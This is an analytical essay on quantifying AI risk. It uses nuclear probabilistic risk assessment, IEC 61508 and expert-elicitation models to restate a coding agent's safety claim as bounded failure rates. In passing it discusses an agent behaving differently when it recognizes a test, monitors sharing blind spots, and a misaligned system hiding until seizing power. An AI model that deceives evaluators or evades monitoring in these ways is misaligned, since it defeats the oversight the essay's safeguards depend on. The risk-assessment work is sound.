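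### Models that simulate expert estimates

More recent work applies simulation to narrower harms, for which some data exist. The method that Murray and colleagues developed at SaferAI, a risk-management organization, estimates the yearly damage from a type of cyberattack as

attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success.

Experts consider an AI model that can reliably solve benchmark tasks up to a certain difficulty. They estimate each quantity for attackers who have that model, giving a best guess, a range and their confidence in the range. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) says that early risk models must rely heavily on experts because there is so little historical precedent. It adds that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also uses expert estimates.

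The software fits a curve to each answer. In each round of the simulation, it picks one expert, draws a value for each quantity from that expert's curves and calculates the damage. Because it uses one expert at a time, it keeps an optimist's answers together, unlike Bates's shuffling. But the final curve still merges each expert's uncertainty with the disagreement between experts.

All the randomness in this simulation represents ignorance. Murray and colleagues mention nested loops like those in the weld-cracking study, but left them out to keep the first version simple. Their result is therefore a probability curve for *average* yearly damage, which is easy to mistake for a forecast of next year's damage. Suppose all the experts agree that a $10 billion attack has a 10% chance of happening each year. The curve would then be a single spike at $1 billion, even though there would be no damage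 in about nine years out of ten and $10 billion of damage in the other.

In the paper's abstract, Murray and colleagues promise claims of the form "X% probability of more than $Y in annual damages." The single loop instead supports another of the paper's examples, 90% confidence that *expected* annual damage will exceed $1 billion. They warn that their method probably underestimates total risk when extreme events do much of the damage, and advise modeling those events separately. They do not claim to have included every route to a successful attack.

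*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine attack scenarios. Current AI raised the estimated risk in seven of them. Nine human experts gave estimates for one scenario, and language models simulating experts supplied estimates on a larger scale. The simulated experts were less uncertain than the human ones, especially about more capable AI. Because simulated experts can share one model's blind spots, their agreement is weak evidence that little is unknown. The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet.

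*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), by Wisakanto and colleagues, has assessors place each scenario in a band of likelihood and a band of severity instead of giving precise figures. The bands span powers of ten. To judge likelihood, assessors multiply the probability that a capability exists, the probability that someone misuses it and the probability that harm follows. They also record their assumptions and sources of uncertainty. Wide bands avoid false precision, but a known 1% chance of disaster and a 1% suspicion that disaster is certain belong in the same band, so readers need the written record to tell which one the assessor meant.

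| Forecast | Form of the result | Treatment of chance and ignorance |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | One probability, with a range from sensitivity tests | Merges them |
| Bates | A distribution of possible risks | Treats the spread as ignorance, though each answer already mixes the two |
| Murray and colleagues | A distribution of average yearly damage | Shows ignorance and averages out chance |
| Wisakanto and colleagues | Bands, with written assumptions | Merges them in the band, but the notes can separate them |

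### When the separation changes a decision

Suppose a government must decide whether to allow a powerful AI system into use everywhere, a step that nobody could reverse. The system would bring a benefit of 10, and a catastrophe would cause a harm of 300. The risk of catastrophe is 5%, so the expected value of allowing the system is 10 − 0.05 × 300 = −5, compared with 0 for refusing. If the government must make a permanent choice now, it should refuse, whether the 5% reflects chance or ignorance.

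Now suppose the government can wait. In one case, the 5% risk of catastrophe is pure chance that no study could reduce. In the other, the design has a 10% probability of being bad, with a 50% risk of catastrophe, and a 90% probability of being sound, with no risk. A year's study would show whether the design is bad, but would forfeit a tenth of the benefit. The government could instead run a small trial, which would bring no benefit itself. A bad design would have the same 50% chance of failing in the trial, but the loss would be only 3.

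| Course of action | The 5% is chance | The 5% is mostly ignorance |
|---|---|---|
| Allow it everywhere now | −5 | −5 |
| Refuse forever | 0 | 0 |
| Study for a year, then decide | 0 | +8.1 |
| Run one small trial, then decide | −0.15 | +1.85 |

If the 5% risk reflects ignorance about whether the design is sound, the government can use the study to go ahead only in the 90% of cases where it is, for an expected value of 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. A clean trial would also help, lowering the probability of a bad design from 10% to about 5.3%, which is enough to make full use worthwhile. If the 5% is chance, neither the study nor the trial can change the decision. The money would then be better spent on making the system safer, since cutting the risk to 2% would raise the expected value of allowing it to +4.

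A study is worth something only if its result could change the decision. If it detects 60% of bad designs and never raises a false alarm, it is worth about 2.5. If it detects only 40%, it is worth nothing, because the government should refuse even after a clean result. Murray and colleagues suggest directing research to the experiments that could most change the uncertainty about a risk. By this reasoning, a smaller reduction in uncertainty can be worth more than a larger one if only the smaller one would change what someone does.

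The best defense of Bates's interest in distributions is an analogy to a house with a 10% yearly risk of fire. The owner then learns that houses wired by one bad electrician have a 50% risk and all others about 1%. The owner should find out who did the wiring before paying for expensive insurance. The similar question Bates identified for AI is whether people could contain a system that was trying to take power. Survey answers to this question accounted for much of the difference between the low-risk and high-risk simulations.

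But a distribution helps only if its possibilities correspond to something that people could find out or control. A critic pointed out that a 10% risk can be an even chance of 9.9% or 10.1%, an even chance of 1% or 19%, or a 10% chance of 99.1% and otherwise 0.1%. The average is the same in all three cases, but research appears much more valuable in some than in others. The electrician's name is on record somewhere, but a survey of opinions doesn't reveal whether people could find out any comparable fact about AI.

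The small trial also depends on a bad design misbehaving early. Carlsmith warns that a misaligned system with long-term goals might behave well long after release, until seizing power was worth the risk of being caught. In that case, a trial that found no problems would be no reason to go ahead.

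## Restating a claim about rare misbehavior as reliability engineers would

Fifty years ago, nuclear engineers had much the same problem as today's forecasters of AI catastrophe. They had to estimate how often a reactor core would melt when no core of the type they studied had yet done so, and at first they badly misjudged their own ignorance. Their later methods, and the way industrial safety standards treat software, suggest a better way to state the claim that a coding agent's harmful acts are "very unlikely."

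### From one number to a family of curves

Kaplan and Garrick later tried to answer critics of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975). The reactors it covered had run for about 200 reactor-years without a meltdown. By the 3/n formula, that record rules out only meltdown rates above about 1 in 67 per reactor per year. The study's estimate was 1 in 20,000, about 300 times lower.

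Nearly all of that difference came from analysis. The team drew event trees, which trace what could follow an initial failure, and fault trees, which work back from a system failure to the component failures that could cause it. They then filled in the probabilities from data on pumps, valves and human errors. They judged that the result could be wrong by a factor of about five in either direction.

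The NRC asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the work. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) praised the method. They could not tell whether the estimate was too high or too low, but they were certain that its error bands were too narrow.

One of the study's examples concerns three neighboring control rods, which stop the nuclear reaction when they move into the core. Each fails about once in 10,000 tries. If the rods fail independently, all three fail together once in a trillion tries. If one failure in 100 makes the other two rods fail as well, all three fail once in a million. It was unclear which figure was closer to the truth, so the study used their geometric mean, one in a billion. A simple average gives about one in two million, which is 500 times higher. Bates's geometric mean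 lowered the estimated risk of AI catastrophe in much the same way.

Supporters of nuclear power also thought the error bands were too narrow. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* concluded that the study's average risk was 12 times too high, but that its error bands were too narrow by a factor of 13. According to WISE International, an anti-nuclear group, the NRC responded to the Lewis review by saying it no longer considered the overall risk figure reliable.

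Kaplan and Garrick's remedy was a family of curves. Each curve describes chance by showing how often accidents of at least a given size happen. An analyst who is unsure of the curve draws several, one for each level of confidence, and the gap between them represents ignorance. For the coding agent, an analyst might be 50% confident that incidents affecting 100 or more customers happen less than once in 50 years, and 95% confident that they happen less than once in two years.

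The NRC adopted this way of thinking in NUREG-1150, its 1990 study of five plants. *Perspectives and Uses*, the part that discusses the results, gives each plant a probability distribution for the frequency of core damage. The 95th percentile is 10 to 100 times the 5th. For the Grand Gulf plant in Mississippi, the median is about 1 in a million per year, but the 95th percentile is above 1 in 100,000. The NRC advised readers to be cautious about any frequency below 1 in 100,000, because the analysts might have left something out.

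### Different treatments for different kinds of ignorance

The NRC's current guidance is Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues' *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (2017). PRA stands for probabilistic risk assessment, the method that the 1975 study pioneered. The trees describe chance, so the guidance is almost entirely about ignorance, which it divides into parameter, model and completeness uncertainty. The last column of the table applies the same division to the coding agent.

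| Kind of ignorance | Nuclear example | What analysts do about it | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter | How often a type of pump fails | Give the value a distribution and carry it through the calculation | The failure rate on tasks like the tests |
| Model | How pump seals behave when they lose cooling | Repeat the analysis under other credible assumptions and see whether the decision changes | Whether the agent behaves differently when it recognizes a test |
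| Completeness, known gap | Accidents during shutdown, if left out | Add them, or show that even a pessimistic estimate is small | Harms that the judge did not look for |
| Completeness, unknown gap | A failure nobody has thought of | Keep safety margins, monitor and correct | The same |

Analysts usually compare the average of the distribution with the regulator's limit. In a typical nuclear assessment this average falls around the 70th to 80th percentile, so it is more cautious than the median. It still doesn't show how bad the worst tenth of the possibilities are.

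An error in one row can also create a gap in another. In one example from Drouin and colleagues, ignoring what two valves share, the mistake Apostolakis and Kaplan described, makes the estimated average failure probability 2.7 times too low. Software for these calculations normally discards accident sequences below some cutoff, so a sequence that looks rarer than it is may disappear from the analysis.

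### Random and systematic failures

IEC 61508, an international standard for the electronic systems that keep industrial equipment safe, distinguishes random hardware failures, which come from wear, as when a relay burns out, from *systematic failures*. A systematic failure comes from a flaw in the design and recurs whenever its triggering conditions recur. The ILO Encyclopaedia, a reference work on workplace safety, lists triggers such as a particular combination of inputs or an environmental condition.

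The standard sets numerical targets for four safety integrity levels. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Concepts and Requirements*, relate these targets to random hardware failures and note that railway signaling often has to meet the highest level. Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, calculates how much failure-free operation would support each target at 95% confidence.

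| Level | Highest failure rate per demand | Failure-free demands | Highest failure rate per hour | Failure-free hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 30 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 300 | 1 in 1 million | 3 million |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 in 10 million | 30 million |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1 in 100 million | 300 million |

The coding agent's 30,000 clean tests are exactly the number needed for the highest level in the per-demand column, but that column is for functions that a plant seldom needs, such as an emergency shutdown. A copy of the agent that does six ten-minute tasks an hour, with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 per task, could do harm 6 times in 10,000 hours, which is 60 times the hourly limit for the lowest level. A claim about a failure rate therefore has to include how often people will use the system.

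The standard sets no numerical targets for systematic failures, which include all software failures. Ladkin (2020) explains in *What do we know about software reliability?* that these probabilities were left out deliberately. The standard instead uses "systematic capability", a non-numerical judgment of how suitable a component is for a given level, based mainly on how rigorously engineers developed it.

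One of Ladkin's examples shows why experience alone may not reveal a systematic fault. A developer assured assessors that its software did not depend on GPS signals, and had tried to prevent any such dependence. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working properly. Runs with a GPS signal would have missed the fault, however many there were.

### Which kind of failure AI misbehavior is

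A language model doesn't wear out. Its tendency to do harm comes from training, and every copy has it, so replacing one copy with another changes nothing. By these tests, its failures are systematic. But an agent that samples its tokens can handle the same task safely 9,999 times and do harm the next time, which looks much more like a random failure.

One way to test the classification is to ask whether a spare would help. A second identical unit helps a great deal against random hardware failures, because the two seldom fail at the same moment. Suppose the coding agent's harmful acts go ahead only if two copies, given the same task, separately choose the same act. How much the second copy helps depends on how the failure rate of 1 in 10,000 arises.

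| Source of the 1-in-10,000 failure rate | Failure rate with two copies |
|---|---|
| Every task carries a 1-in-10,000 chance of harm | 1 in 100 million |
| One task in 100 carries a 1% chance of harm, the rest none | 1 in 1 million |
| One task in 10,000 always leads to harm, the rest never | 1 in 10,000 |

Failures in the top row are like random hardware failures, and in the bottom row the second copy is useless. Real agents probably fall between the two, since Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request could change its risk by several powers of ten. A developer can investigate the cause of a harmful act by rerunning the task a thousand times with new random seeds. If the act recurs in most runs, a trigger in the task is responsible. If it almost never recurs, the sampling played a large part.

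AI misbehavior therefore has a systematic cause but often occurs at random times, which is enough to make a failure rate meaningful. The same holds for ordinary software, where the randomness comes from the inputs, and Ladkin accepts statistical evaluation of such software under strict conditions. But the rate describes one trained model under stated conditions, and every copy of that model shares the uncertainty about it. Someone who classifies the misbehavior as random is likely to multiply probabilities that are not independent.

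Classifying the misbehavior as "systematic" and leaving out the numbers is no better, because the standard calls for rigorous development in their place. Engineers have decades of practice in specifying, reviewing and testing conventional programs, but nobody has an equivalent list of training practices that reliably keeps harmful tendencies out of a language model.

The third edition of the standard, now in preparation, covers AI only partly. A draft from BSI, the British standards body, covers two classes of AI software, one of them only in combination with extra requirements from another document. According to Genorma's catalogue entry *IEC 61508-1 ED3*, the new AI requirements in Part 1 are limited to hazard and risk analysis and references to outside guidance.

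Applying a method in a new field also means deciding again what counts as chance. Unwin and colleagues warned that the conventions of nuclear risk assessment might not carry over even to a physical model of the same reactor. For the coding agent, it seems best to treat variation between runs as chance and any uncertainty about the trained model as ignorance.

### How much analysis a decision needs

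A full family of curves takes a lot of work, and many decisions don't need one. Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, a risk analyst at Stanford, described six levels of treatment for uncertainty in *Uncertainties in risk analysis* (1996). The examples in the right-hand column are for the coding agent.

| Level | What the analyst provides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The hazard | The agent can delete customers' files |
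| 1 | The worst case | It deletes every file it can reach, for every customer |
| 2 | A plausible upper bound | 11,000 harmful acts a month |
| 3 | A best estimate | Ten harmful acts a month |
| 4 | One probability curve, which merges chance and ignorance | A 5% chance of losing more than $10 million in a year |
| 5 | A family of curves | The chance of such a loss at each level of confidence |

If few customers need the agent to delete anything, Level 0 is enough, because the developer can withhold the permission. Level 2 is enough if the company could accept the upper bound. Here it could not accept 11,000 harmful acts a month but might accept ten, so the decision depends on where the true number falls between them. Level 4 would be enough if the company had to make a single, final choice. Level 5 is worth the extra work when the company can wait, investigate or release the agent gradually,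 because it then needs to know how much of the risk reflects ignorance.

### The coding-agent claim in full

The developer originally claimed that "harmful acts are very unlikely." A reliability engineer would first ask which acts and which agent. The new claim covers deleting a customer's data without permission and sending passwords to outsiders. It applies to the model version the developer tested, with its current instructions and tools, on ordinary programming tasks at 10 million runs a month. The table sets out the rest of the new claim, using the figures from earlier examples and assuming the developer carried out the checks described there.

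| Part of the claim | What the developer can state | What would most reduce the doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate in tests | No harmful act observed in 30,000 separate runs, so the rate is at most 1 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. The judge caught 300 of 300 planted harmful acts, so it probably misses fewer than 1% of that kind | More runs, though only until untested conditions dominate |
| Match between tests and use | Reviewers found a similar test for each of 3,000 tasks drawn at random from a customer trial. Assuming the worst about any other tasks, the rate in use is at most 11 in 10,000, or 11,000 acts a month, at 85% confidence | Monitored use by real customers |
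| Behavior when the agent suspects a test | Assumed to be the same as in real use, without a measurement | Paired tests and inspection of the model's internal activity |
| Best estimate | An even chance that the rate is below one in a million, or ten acts a month. This is a judgment that the tests cannot confirm | Monitored use by real customers |
| Shared unknowns | A 5% belief in a flaw that some future library version would trigger in every copy. The two monitors use the same model and may share a blind spot | Inspection with a known catch rate, and harmful acts planted to test both monitors together |
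| Failures not analyzed | Copying private code into public projects, attacks by users, agents that communicate with one another, and anything nobody has thought of | Outside reviewers and reports from customers |

The confidence falls to 85% because the second row depends on three bounds, each with a 5% chance of being wrong. The 85% also depends on the assumption in the third row, so a reader who doubts that assumption can't rely on the 11 in 10,000.

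The developer also needs to state in advance what would make it withdraw the claim. Any change to the model, its instructions or its tools should be enough, because the tests covered a different system. The same harmful act in two customers' systems under similar circumstances should also be enough, because it would suggest a shared fault. The developer could also commit to withdrawing its best estimate, one in a million, after two harmful acts in the first 100,000 customer runs. If that estimate were correct, two would occur in only about one of every 200 sets of 100,000 runs. A single harmful act would call for a pause and a replay of the run.

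### What the rewrite does to the decision

Suppose permission to delete files is worth $100,000 to the company, and an outbreak of deletions caused by the library flaw would cost $10 million. The permission is worth granting only if the chance of the flaw is below 1%. A manager who reads "very unlikely" as 0.1% will grant it. In the rewritten claim, the chance is 5%, so the expected loss is $500,000 and the manager should refuse.

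It also lets the manager work out, before paying for an inspection, how accurate one must be to change that answer. The inspection described earlier, which finds 60% of such flaws, would leave the belief at 2.1%, which is still too high. An inspection with the same 2% false-alarm rate would have to find more than 81% of flaws to lower it enough.

For the other harms, the claim supports releasing the agent in stages. Runs by randomly chosen customers are samples of real use, so a month with no harmful acts removes most of the doubt about whether the tests were representative. The table assumes that monitors catch practically every harmful act and that each earlier stage had none.

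| Month | Share of customers | Runs | Upper bound on the failure rate beforehand | Expected harmful acts at that bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 100,000 | 11 in 10,000 | 110 |
| 2 | 10% | 1 million | 3 in 100,000 | 30 |
| 3 | 100% | 10 million | 2.7 in 1 million | 27 |

On the same evidence, releasing the agent to everyone at once would have risked 11,000 harmful acts in the first month. With staged release, the figure never exceeds 110, and the company reaches full release just two months later. Staging does little about the library flaw, so throughout the release the company should withhold permission to delete.

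### What the EU code asks for

The European Commission's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, has a safety and security chapter for developers of the most advanced models. Developers who sign it agree to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, meaning large-scale harms such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control over AI. Deleting customer files would not normally count as a systemic risk, but developers could use the same form of claim for risks that do.

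The code largely lets developers choose the form of the estimate, which can be a probability distribution, a risk matrix or a qualitative score such as "moderate." Developers account for uncertainty mainly through a safety margin, which must allow for problems such as tests that failed to draw out a model's full abilities and safeguards that people get around. They must also explain in a report to the EU's AI Office why they consider the risk acceptable, and describe foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

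This last requirement is close to the withdrawal conditions in the rewritten claim. But the code does not require developers to separate a failure rate from their confidence in it. A company could comply by describing the risk in a single word and the margin in a paragraph, which would not help readers tell chance from ignorance any more than "very low" does.

### Objections to putting numbers on safety

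Critics often object that numerical safety claims give false precision. The 1975 study is good evidence for this. Its executive summary compared the risk from 100 reactors with that from meteors, and Lewis and colleagues found that the summary understated the uncertainty and lent itself to misuse. A figure such as "11 in 10,000" could likewise appear in a press release without the assumptions behind it.

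Lewis and colleagues advised analysts to give bounds where the data support nothing better, and to state the limits of knowledge without pressure to quantify what nobody can quantify. The rewritten claim therefore has no numbers in its third and last rows, and a developer should not add them. But Lewis and colleagues did not conclude that analysts should go back to adjectives. "Very unlikely" is less modest than it sounds, since it hides the same ignorance as an unsupported number and no observation can clearly contradict it.

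A more practical objection is that the evidence goes out of date. The NRC describes risk assessments as snapshots in time, and when it compared two plants with their 1975 results, about 15 years had passed. AI developers replace their models within months and may be tempted to carry results over from one model to the next. Lewis and colleagues criticized the 1975 study for similarly extending results from two reactors, examined in detail, to 98 others without widening the error bands to match.

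A new model invalidates the bound from the tests, the best estimate and any inspection of the old model, but the sample of customers' tasks, the list of harms and the small program that controls permissions can remain useful until customers or tools change. Repeating the 30,000 tests would take 10,000 copies of the agent about half an hour. Inspecting the new model would take longer, and a developer that releases models faster than it can inspect them should say that the probability it assigns to a hidden flaw has returned to its starting value.

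The hardest objection to answer is that risk assessments have missed real accidents. In 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. If American reactors had run for about 500 reactor-years by then, the study's estimate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year implied only a 2.5% chance of a meltdown. The upper end of its error band, 1 in 4,000, implied a chance of about 12%. One accident is not enough to determine the true rate, but it favors the higher figure by a factor of almost five.

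The analysis behind the number held up better. According to the NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), the study had identified the risk of small coolant leaks and operator errors, both central to the accident. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not adequately reflect those findings. The regulators should have paid less attention to the total and more to the list of ways a reactor could fail.

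The list also had gaps. By 1990, analysts had recognized that seals on the coolant pumps could fail, and this raised their estimate of the frequency of small leaks at one plant tenfold. In 2011, a single tsunami led to meltdowns in three reactors at Fukushima Daiichi, and a separate frequency for each reactor is little help in estimating the chance of several melting down together.

However a claim is worded, it cannot protect against failures that nobody has listed. For these, Drouin and colleagues rely on safety margins, monitoring and corrective action, which can work whatever the cause. The coding agent's developer can do the same by limiting the agent's permissions and preparing to stop every copy quickly. If customers start 10 million runs a month, a shutdown that takes a day exposes about 330,000 runs to a newly discovered fault, compared with about 14,000 for one that takes an hour.
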